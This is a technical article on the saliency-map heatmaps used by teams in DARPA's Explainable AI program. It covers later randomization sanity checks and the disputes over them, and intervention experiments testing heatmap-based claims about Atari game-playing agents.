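# Saliency-map explanations in DARPA's Explainable AI program and the tests that questioned them

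## The DARPA program and the heatmaps its teams used

Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US Department of Defense. From 2017 to 2021, it paid university and industry teams to build machine-learning systems that could explain their outputs to users. Several teams worked with saliency maps. A saliency map is a heatmap over an input, usually an image, that scores how much each part supposedly matters to a model's output. If an image classifier outputs "cat", for example, the map might color the cat's face red and the sofa behind it blue. From 2018, researchers began to test whether such maps reflect what a network actually computes, and some widely used kinds did badly. These tests overlapped with the program, but the timing alone does not show that DARPA changed course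 in response to the criticism.

### What DARPA asked for

DARPA founded the program with a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, published on 10 August 2016. In it, DARPA argued that older AI systems reasoned over symbols, so a trace of their steps could serve as an explanation. It said that neural networks and other newer methods build their own internal representations from data, which makes them more effective but harder to explain. The agency wanted explanations for end users, the people who depend on a system's output in their work. One of its examples was an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm flagged some activity for further investigation.

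DARPA let teams choose their technique. They could modify deep networks to learn more explainable features ("deep explanation"), use models with a more readable structure, or treat any model as a black box and infer a simpler approximation from its behavior. Most heatmaps fit the first approach. Those made by masking parts of an image are closer to the third, since making them requires only a model's inputs and outputs.

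David Gunning managed the program. His 2016 slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, projected 8 to 12 technical teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each, plus one team on the psychology of explanation. Work began in May 2017 with eleven technical teams. The psychology team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator, according to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an account of the first year by Gunning and Aha, the head of the evaluation. The program had an 18-month phase of demonstrations, then a 30-month phase of evaluations. It ended in 2021, according to XAITK, the website of its public software toolkit.

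Each technical team worked on data analytics, autonomy, or both. In data analytics, a system classifies events in video, images and text, and an analyst has to decide which of its recommendations are worth pursuing. In autonomy, a system learns by trial and reward to control something like a simulated drone, and an operator has to decide which missions to give it. A heatmap for a classifier has to explain only one decision about one image, whereas a drone or a game-playing agent makes thousands of decisions in sequence, and the reason for any one of them may lie in what happens several steps later.

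### How the heatmaps are made

Take a network that receives an image $x$ and computes a score $y^c$ for each class $c$, such as "cat". The simplest saliency map is the plain gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel:

$$M_p = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial x_p}$$

A large value means that a tiny change in pixel $p$ would change the score a lot. Computing these values takes one backward pass through the network, similar to the one in a training step, but with the derivatives carried back to the pixels.

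Sensitivity differs from contribution. Suppose a model's score is $3a + 0.5b$, and the input has $a = 0$ and $b = 10$. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$, so $a$ looks six times as important, even though the whole score of 5 comes from $b$. Gradient times input, $x_p \cdot \partial y^c / \partial x_p$, corrects this by giving 0 for $a$ and 5 for $b$. In a deep network, the products no longer divide the score as cleanly. Multiplying by the input also makes the map partly reflect the image itself, so a pixel with value zero gets a score of zero whatever the network does with it.

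Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Many networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In an ordinary backward pass, the derivative flows through such a unit only if the unit was active on the way forward. Guided Backpropagation adds a second condition, that the signal coming back is itself positive:

$$R_i^{\,l} = \mathbf{1}[a_i^{\,l} > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_i^{\,l+1} > 0]\;R_i^{\,l+1}$$

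Here $a_i^{\,l}$ is the input to unit $i$ in layer $l$, and $R$ is the signal passed back toward the pixels. Discarding the negative signals produces crisp maps full of edges and textures, but these maps are no longer derivatives of the class score, so they can't be interpreted as simply as the plain gradient.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) gives up that sharpness. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer, the last place in the network where features still have a position in the image. The layer consists of many feature maps $A^k$, each a small grid recording where some learned pattern occurs. The method first averages the gradient of the class score over all $Z$ positions $u$ of a feature map, which gives that map a single weight:

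$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u=1}^{Z} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k(u)}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with those weights and keeps only the positive part:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU restricts the map to evidence for the class. When Selvaraju and colleagues left it out, the error in locating objects rose from about 60% to 75%, because the maps also highlighted other things in the picture. The map is coarse, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells for the two standard networks they used. But the method needs no retraining, and $y^c$ can be any differentiable output, including a word in a caption or the answer to a question about an image.

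Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM grid to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and ears and leaves out the dog beside it, because Grad-CAM restricts the map to the cat. The detail that makes the picture look convincing, such as the stripes, comes from Guided Backpropagation, so any weakness in that method carries over into it.

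Perturbation saliency does without gradients. It masks or blurs one patch of the image, runs the network again, and records how far the score falls:

$$S(p) = y^c(x) - y^c(x \text{ with the patch around } p \text{ masked})$$

This measures a real change in the network's output, but it requires one run per patch. The map also depends on the size of the mask and what fills it. Selvaraju and colleagues tried square masks from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. Blank squares are unusual in photographs, so a network may react to the square itself as well as to the loss of what it covers. Blurring alters the image less, and researchers at Oregon State used it on agents that play Atari games.

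Attention maps come from inside the model. A network with an attention mechanism computes a weight for each part of its input and uses those weights in producing its output, so the heatmap is simply a picture of numbers that the network already has. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built one into a network that steers a car from camera images. The network divides each frame into a grid of $L = 200$ cells, each described by a vector of features $x_i$. A small layer $f$ scores every cell, given the network's memory $h$ of earlier frames, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

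$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp f(x_i, h)}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} \exp f(x_j, h)}$$

The network multiplies each cell's features by that cell's weight before it computes the steering, so a weight near zero almost removes the cell's features from the calculation. A high weight shows only that the features reached the later layers, where they may still have no effect on the steering. Kim and Canny made this point and added a masking step to find which highlighted regions do affect the steering.

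Captioning models call for a map per word. Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, turned masking around: they kept a single region or video frame, removed everything else, and checked how probable the word still was. If $q_i(w)$ is the probability of word $w$ when the model has only region $i$ to go on, the loss of information is

$$\mathrm{Loss}(i, w) = \log \frac{1}{q_i(w)}$$

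If the model gives the word a probability of 0.5 when it gets only one region, that region's loss is 0.69. If the probability is 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Ramanishka and colleagues flip the sign of the losses and rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so that the most informative region is brightest. One of their motivating questions was whether a captioning model produces "woman" because it recognized a woman or because "A woman" is a likely way to begin a sentence. The rescaling can hide the answer because it stretches even small differences, so the map has a bright spot even when the word is about equally probable whichever region the model gets.

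### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Selvaraju and colleagues define the faithfulness of a visualization as its ability to accurately explain the function that the model learned. A map is plausible if it looks to a person like a good reason for the output. A map can have either property without the other. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and looks wrong, while a map that highlights the boat looks right but misleads people about what the network uses.

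Selvaraju and colleagues describe a similar case. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine, but its accuracy fell to 82% on new pictures. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set by gender without enlarging it, accuracy rose to 90%. The maps were useful here because they looked wrong, and the improvement after retraining gave some independent evidence that the problem they revealed was real.

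Many common tests of heatmaps measure plausibility or something near it. In the "pointing game", a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the labeled object. This compares the map with the photograph and involves the network only indirectly. To measure faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with masking maps of the same network across 2,510 images. The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical ordering, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Both Grad-CAM methods did better than Guided Backpropagation, but the agreement was still weak, and the masking maps are themselves only a rough standard.

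More attractive maps were not always better at showing which object they depicted. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps of images containing two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. Workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, no better than guessing, and 53% of the time with Deconvolution, an older method whose maps the researchers judged less attractive. With Guided Grad-CAM, they were right 61% of the time.

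In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the network more than 99.99% confident that it contained an airliner. The Grad-CAM maps for "cat" and "dog" still highlighted the animals, which the researchers took as a sign of robustness. But this also means that a sensible-looking map for "cat" can accompany a decision that had nothing to do with cats, because the map shows where the evidence for a given class lies, not why the network chose a different one.

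DARPA's stated aim was for users to "appropriately trust" AI systems. That requires explanations that are faithful to the network, because a persuasive map can raise a user's trust whether or not the system deserves it. Yet Gunning and Aha judged explanations by their effect on people, which meant experiments with users. Such experiments do not by themselves check whether a map matches what the network does.

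### Which teams used heatmaps

Heatmaps were one of many techniques in the program. The table is based on two early DARPA accounts of the teams' work: the article by Gunning and Aha, and an earlier program update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017).

| Lead organization | Problem area | Main approach to explanation | Heatmap method in the early accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
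| UC Berkeley | Both | Deep networks with explanations in words and images | Attention maps, caption-guided saliency |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Causal models, built by experimenting on a network | None named |
| UCLA | Both | Graphs that break a scene or task into parts | None named |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | Programs whose choice points a network learns to fill | Saliency visualization |
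| PARC | Autonomy | Cognitive model of a simulated drone's controller | None named |
| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Reinforcement learning with more readable policies | None named |
| SRI International | Analytics | Evidence from attention, with written justifications | Attention maps |
| Raytheon BBN | Analytics | Neurons matched to concepts, and structured arguments | Grad-CAM, neuron visualization |
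| UT Dallas | Analytics | Probabilistic logic | None named |
| Texas A&M | Analytics | Simple models that imitate deep ones | Heat maps of predictive features |
| Rutgers | Analytics | Well-chosen training examples | None named |

Raytheon BBN's team had the most direct link to a well-known method, because its members included Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra, two of the inventors of Grad-CAM. The team's system answered questions about images and highlighted the image regions tied to the individual neurons that most influenced an answer. These pictures were one of four modes of explanation in its design. The others were plain-language statements, similar cases from the training data, and reasons for rejecting the alternative answers.

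Berkeley's team included John Canny, co-author of the driving study, and Kate Saenko of Boston University, who worked on the caption method. Gunning and Aha cite both papers in describing the team's work. Grad-CAM dates from October 2016, the caption paper from December 2016, and the driving paper from March 2017. All three methods existed before the program began, so researchers brought them into XAI rather than inventing them there. The program could provide a setting in which to combine them with other explanations and test them on users.

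SRI's team, which included researchers from Toronto, Guelph and San Diego, built its system for answering questions about images and film around attention. It planned "show-and-tell" explanations, with a written justification beside the visual evidence. Gunning and Aha describe the attention modules as localizing the evidence used for each task. That wording assumes that attention is a faithful explanation. Attention weights show which information passed through the network, but a further test is needed to establish whether the network used it.

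At Texas A&M, the heat maps appeared alongside clusters of topics. Much of the data was text from news sites and social media, so the maps could highlight words as well as pixels. Berkeley, SRI, Raytheon BBN and Oregon State also paired images with language, so the sentences, rather than the images, may have helped users who did better with one of these systems.

Oregon State's team worked on the harder problem of explaining sequential decisions. It tested its work in a real-time strategy game, with an interface that let a user search thousands of an agent's decisions for the ones worth examining. The team trained a second network to reduce each decision to a few features, asked experts to describe those features, and offered saliency tools to help users understand them further. Gunning and Aha report that the team was still investigating whether saliency helps explain sequential decisions.

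## Randomization tests: do the heatmaps depend on what the model learned?

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If a heatmap method gives about the same map for that network as for a trained one, the map can't be explaining what the trained network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain, turned this idea into two tests. They published the tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* in October 2018, the second year of DARPA's program.

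### The two tests

For the parameter randomization test, the researchers made a saliency map for an image with a trained network, replaced learned weights with random numbers, and made the map again. They did this in two ways. In the first, they started at the output layer and randomized each layer in turn down to the input, until no learned weights remained. In the second, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the others intact, to see how much the map depended on that layer.

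For the data randomization test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 8, and trained new networks on them. The networks memorized the shuffled labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers compared the maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels. They argued that if shuffling the diagnoses in a set of CT scans left the maps unchanged, the maps would not help explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

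For photographs, the researchers used Inception v3, a classifier trained on the labeled images in ImageNet, and randomized it in 17 steps. They also used small networks that classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The digit networks were right 98.7% to 99.2% of the time. The researchers ran the label-shuffling test only on the small networks, so its results are weaker evidence about photographs.

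Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps with rank correlation, which compares the order in which the maps rank the pixels. They computed it both with and without the signs of the values. For photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. To calibrate these measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. Every measure averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a score well above zero indicates a real resemblance.

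### A four-pixel example

A linear model shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose the score is the sum of each pixel times its weight, and the input is (0, 1, 1, 0), with two bright pixels in the middle. Replacing the weights (2, −1, 0.5, 3) with (−1, 2, 1, 0.5) changes the score from −0.5 to 3.

| Map | Original weights | New weights | Rank correlation, with signs | Rank correlation, absolute values |
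|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, −1, 0.5, 3) | (−1, 2, 1, 0.5) | −0.80 | −0.63 |
| Gradient times input | (0, −1, 0.5, 0) | (0, 2, 1, 0) | −0.33 | 1.00 |

The gradient map is the list of weights, so it changes at every pixel. Gradient times input stays at zero for the two dark pixels, whatever the weights. At the bright pixels, its absolute values double, from 1 and 0.5 to 2 and 1. A heatmap that ignores signs and scales its colors to the brightest pixel would look identical for the two models, and it would look like the input.

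Gradient times input describes both the trained and the randomized model exactly. For each model, its values add up to the score, and a dark pixel contributes nothing. A map can therefore look the same after the weights change and still be correct.

### Which maps changed

The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in both tests, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. On an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's bone age, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a trained network and a completely random one. Shuffling the labels changed the Guided Backpropagation maps, but they still marked most of a handwritten 0 as evidence for the network's answer.

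For two other methods, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlations did not always match how the heatmaps looked. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the result by the difference between the two images. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible in the heatmaps after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high. The rank correlation with signs fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, as one might expect from the four-pixel example.

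SSIM also doesn't support Grad-CAM's pass. By that measure, Grad-CAM's maps of photographs stayed about as similar to the original maps after randomization as those of the two methods that failed.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no trained model. To see where the edges might come from, Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up to give an output $\ell$. Away from the border, its gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

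$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if it isn't. In a flat part of the image, all nine neighboring ReLUs are in the same state, so the gradient has the same value throughout. Near an edge, some are on and others off, which changes the value and draws an outline. This happens even with a random filter. The researchers suggested only tentatively that something similar occurs in deep networks. They also cited a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, who found that under certain conditions Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

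### The program's methods

Raytheon BBN's team had listed Grad-CAM among its techniques, and the 2018 results gave the team no reason to drop it. The early DARPA accounts of BBN's work don't mention Guided Grad-CAM. An analyst who used that variant to see which details of an object mattered to the model might have been looking mostly at the edges in the photograph.

Adebayo and colleagues were not auditing DARPA's program and never mention the agency. They didn't test attention maps, which the Berkeley and SRI teams used, and they tested only one masking method, in an appendix.

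Huber, Limmer and André (2021) filled much of the gap for masking methods in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained deep reinforcement learning agents on Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, then randomized each agent's network from the output layer down and compared maps for 1,000 moments of each game. Two of the five methods they tested had ties to teams in the program. "Noise Sensitivity" is the blurring method from Oregon State, and Kate Saenko of Berkeley's team co-authored RISE, which covers the image with random masks. The maps from RISE and most of the other methods depended on the learned weights about as strongly as those from the best gradient methods.

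Noise Sensitivity was an exception. Its maps changed little when the researchers randomized the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's decision. They traced the problem to the formula. If $q(I,a)$ is the value that the agent assigns to action $a$ in frame $I$, and $I'$ is the frame with one patch blurred, the patch scores

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(q(I,a) - q(I',a)\big)^2$$

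This formula counts changes in the value of every action. Suppose an agent rates left, right and fire at 5, 2 and 1, and so moves left. If blurring a patch lowers fire to −3, the patch scores 8, although the value of moving left hasn't changed. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change in the chosen action's value, the map depended far more on the output layer. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. But the new formula can miss patches that affect the agent's choice. If blurring raised the value of moving right from 2 to 6, the agent would move right instead, yet the patch would score zero.

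The other exception was LIME, a method that switches segments of the image on and off. Its maps were very similar before and after randomization on the edge-direction measure, but not on the other two. Huber and colleagues attributed this to the borders between segments, which stay in place whatever the network does.

### Disputes over the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images confounds the parameter test. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network can respond only to that digit, and a trained network should respond to it too, so correct maps of the two networks may look alike. They suspected a similar problem in ImageNet, where many photographs have a single object in the center.

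They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of what a random one responds to. In one task, they paired photographs from two different groups of classes and trained a network to label only the photograph from the first group. When an espresso appeared beside a baboon, the Guided Backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random network. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient.

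The evidence is a set of example maps, without similarity scores over many images. It shows that Guided Backpropagation can depend on what a network learned. But when someone debugs an ordinary classifier, the map might still look the same if the network had learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they conclude that this requirement may be too weak to help anyone choose between methods.

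Integrated Gradients has a stronger defense. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the final multiplication by the input and repeated the parameter test on an Inception network. After they randomized a few layers, the maps looked random, and SSIM was about half as high as with the multiplication. So the bird-shaped outline came from the input, and the gradients did depend on the weights. On a text classifier, the maps were sensitive to the weights with or without the multiplication, because adding up many values to get one score per word largely cancels the input's contribution. Results from images therefore may not carry over to the word heatmaps that some DARPA teams made. This defense doesn't apply to Guided Backpropagation, which doesn't multiply by the input.

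The similarity measures have a more basic flaw, according to Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor, which counts as an excellent result. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would come out on top. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good performance may come from the noise.

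Binder and colleagues also objected to starting the randomization at the output layer. The lower layers still contain what they learned, and if they don't respond to a patch of grass, randomizing the layers above can't make the output depend on it. The grass should therefore be dark in a faithful map both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong. Suppose a neuron receives two equally large groups of signals, one at least five times as strong as the other. Binder and colleagues proved that if random weights give the strong group a positive total, the chance that the weak group outweighs it is at most about 6%.

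This argument covers partly random networks. It doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues had replaced every weight.

Guided Backpropagation did better in a separate experiment. Binder and colleagues took the 30 regions that each map ranked highest, replaced them one by one with blurred copies, and measured how far the network's confidence fell. Over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, confidence fell substantially more for regions chosen by Guided Backpropagation than for those chosen by plain gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. But blurring removes edges, which most image classifiers probably rely on, so a map of the edges might do fairly well here even if it hardly depended on the network. The researchers also note that partly blurred photographs are unlike the images the network learned from. They recommend using randomization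 only to check whether a map changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. Their first version averages the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of an image, which removes much of the noise before the comparison. Gradient methods did worse with this version, as expected from the noise argument, while Guided Backpropagation's results hardly changed. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

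Their second version does without similarity measures. It randomizes the whole network and records how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's values, $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map from the random network. If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. On this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient, which reverses the order from 2018. Grad-CAM ranked slightly below randomly generated maps in some settings. The maps from all ten methods changed at least a little, so Hedström and colleagues say that all of them pass if the test is treated as pass-or-fail.

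That is a lenient standard, and the new tests are only modestly more reliable than the original. They scored between 0.53 and 0.74 for reliability, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.52 to 0.69 for the original. Among the program's methods, Grad-CAM's advantage over its guided variant is therefore less certain than it seemed in 2018. Still, none of these critics disputes that a Guided Backpropagation map of an ordinary photograph can look nearly the same when the network is random, and that is reason enough not to rely on how convincing such a map looks.

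### Why a pass is not enough

A faithful method must be able to give different maps for two networks that compute different things for different reasons. Its maps therefore have to depend on the weights, but that dependence isn't enough to make them faithful. A method that computed the plain gradient and then flipped the map from left to right would pass a randomization test, because its output would change whenever the weights changed, yet it would highlight the wrong side of every image. Attention maps would probably pass too, even where the highlighted features had no effect on the output, because a network computes its attention with learned weights.

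Designers can also modify a method until it passes the randomization tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a version of gradient times input that compares the gradients of all the class scores, instead of using only the chosen class, and sets some pixels to zero based on the comparison. The new maps pass, but passing alone doesn't establish that the network used the remaining pixels.

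In the Atari study, SARFA, a masking method designed to isolate the reasons for one action, passed the randomization test but gave mixed results on a more direct test. Huber and colleagues hid an entire game frame and uncovered its pixels in the order given by the map. They measured how strongly the agent came to prefer its original action over the alternatives, so a higher score is better. In Pac-Man, SARFA scored 1.70 when they hid the frame in black, compared with 0.06 for random maps. When they hid it with random noise, SARFA scored −0.74, which was worse than the −0.22 for random maps. Using noise to make the SARFA maps as well raised this score to 1.12, but those maps did about as badly as random ones on black frames. The maps depended on the agent's weights in a way that was specific to one kind of mask.

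### Random baselines after heatmaps

Researchers still run the parameter test on new explanation methods. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), for example, the maps lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomized. Researchers have also applied the idea to language models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized copies of those models. In many settings, automated scores for how well a short description fits each feature were similar for the trained and random models. The trained models had more abstract features in their later layers, but the scores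 did not reflect this. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder itself at or near random values. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 for interpretability and 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's behavior, while the partly random ones scored 0.87 and 0.73.

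## Intervention experiments: do the heatmaps explain behaviour?

In an intervention experiment, researchers keep the trained network fixed, change one thing in its input or environment, and check whether the result fits the explanation that someone drew from a heatmap. A randomization test instead changes the network and keeps the input fixed. Game-playing agents suit intervention experiments because people often use heatmaps to explain an agent's strategy, and researchers can use that proposed strategy to predict what the agent will do in situations the heatmap doesn't cover.

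### Oregon State's maps of Atari agents

Oregon State led one of the program's teams. Its blurring method comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, who credit a DARPA contract. Their agents had two outputs: an "actor" that scores the possible actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward. To make a map, they blurred a small patch of the current frame and measured how much each output changed. If $I$ is the frame, $A(I)$ a blurred copy of it, and $M_{ij}$ a soft round mask centered on pixel $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

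$$I' = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A(I) \odot M_{ij}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The frame is blurred at the center of the mask and fades back to normal around it. In the actor's map, a patch scores half the sum of the squared changes in all the action scores. They did this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which comes to 256 runs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels.

Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. Its saliency map was bright at its own paddle but dark at the ball, and they inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. But they blurred only the current frame, and the agent had a memory of earlier ones. The ball might have been dark because the agent had already predicted its path from those earlier frames.

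Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the Space Invaders agent aimed at individual aliens instead of spraying shots. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks, and can score quickly by opening a tunnel and trapping the ball above the wall. Part of the wall became bright in the critic's map and stayed bright for 70 frames. They described this as the agent entering a "tunneling mode".

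They also ran an experiment in which they knew the right answer. They trained agents to copy an expert, and at the top of each frame they added "hint pixels" that showed the expert's most likely action. For a control group, the hints were random. They couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching the agents play, but the maps clearly differed in all three games. When 31 students watched a pair of Breakout agents, 36% picked the control agent as the more robust one without the maps, and 58% did after seeing them. The same students answered both times, so some might have changed their minds on a second viewing even without the maps.

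The hint experiment is good evidence that the maps can reveal a decisive cue in a known place. Aiming and tunneling are harder to establish because they involve several objects over many frames.

### Claims in the research literature

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers used such maps. They searched 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map for game-playing agents, and found 46 claims about agents' behavior in 11 of them. All 46 claims treated bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 (87%) also proposed an explanation of the behavior. Only three had any further experimental support, which in one case consisted only of more maps from repeated games.

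Eight of the claims, including those about Pong, aiming and tunneling, came from Greydanus and colleagues. Their hint-pixel experiment tested the saliency method, but they ran no separate experiment on any of the eight claims.

Some claims were too vague to test. One claim about a submarine game was that the agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not think of an observation that would refute this. They recommended that each claim state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behavior results. For Breakout, the claim would be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. An experimenter can then move the tunnel and see how the agent responds.

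### Changing pixels and changing the game

A game stores its state, such as where the ball is and which bricks remain, and draws each frame from it. The network chooses an action based on the frame. Blurring a patch of the frame changes the pixels but not the state, and often produces a frame the game could never draw. The network's response to such a frame may reveal little about how it plays. A change in pixels also doesn't necessarily correspond to a change a person would name, such as "the tunnel has moved".

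Changing the state avoids this, because the game then draws a normal frame of the new situation. But it is hard to change only the thing being tested. If an experimenter moves the player closer to one enemy to see how the agent responds to it, the player's distance from every other enemy changes too. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention. Mirroring a whole Breakout screen is cleaner because it keeps the tunnel intact and the ball at the same distance from it.

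The usual software for Atari research emulates the original games and offers no practical way to edit their state. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (*ToyBox*, 2018) therefore began rewriting the games from scratch, so that researchers could pause a game, export and edit its state, and resume play. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (*Toybox*, 2019) extended the collection to Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. They trained agents on the originals and the copies, and found broadly similar performance.

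### Three hypotheses put to the test

Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test three hypotheses on agents trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They made gradient maps, Oregon State's blur maps, and "object maps", which show how the output changes when they paint over an object in the background color.

The Breakout hypothesis was that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. In the original frame, the heatmap was bright around the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if the agent had learned what a tunnel is, this area should stay bright when the tunnel moves. Instead, it grew dimmer when they shifted the wall left and brighter when they shifted it right. Shifting only the wall also changes how easily the ball can reach the tunnel, which might affect the brightness even if the agent aims at tunnels. But the pattern also changed when they mirrored the whole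 scene, including the ball and paddle. They concluded that the brightness depended heavily on location, though they reported only maps for this experiment and no statistics.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player earns points by covering every path on a board while avoiding enemies. The saliency maps often showed the on-screen score as brightly as the player. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways, without changing the reward the agent earned, and averaged 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of play.

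All four changes affected the agent's total reward, typically because the agent died early. Yet the score's brightness in the heatmap followed almost the same course as in the normal game. The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness.

| Displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | Not reported |
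| Changed to a random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one number for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 each step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Atrey and colleagues wrote that only one of the four object-map correlations was statistically significant, but according to their appendix, all except the smallest (0.041) were. The relationship is still weak, since even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

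The experiment also partly supports the maps. They marked the score as important, and changing the score did affect how well the agent played. But they couldn't show how the agent used the score, or which changes would hurt its play the most.

The last hypothesis was that the Amidar agent had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them, because enemies seemed to become brighter as they approached. Atrey and colleagues first checked this in 1,000 frames of ordinary play. In the object maps, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness was mostly close to zero. The clearest exception was one enemy at −0.275, which tended to be brighter when closer. (Another enemy's correlation is printed as −0.298, but its p-value fits −0.030, so this is probably a misprint.) When they then moved the enemies nearer or farther away, the correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was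 significant.

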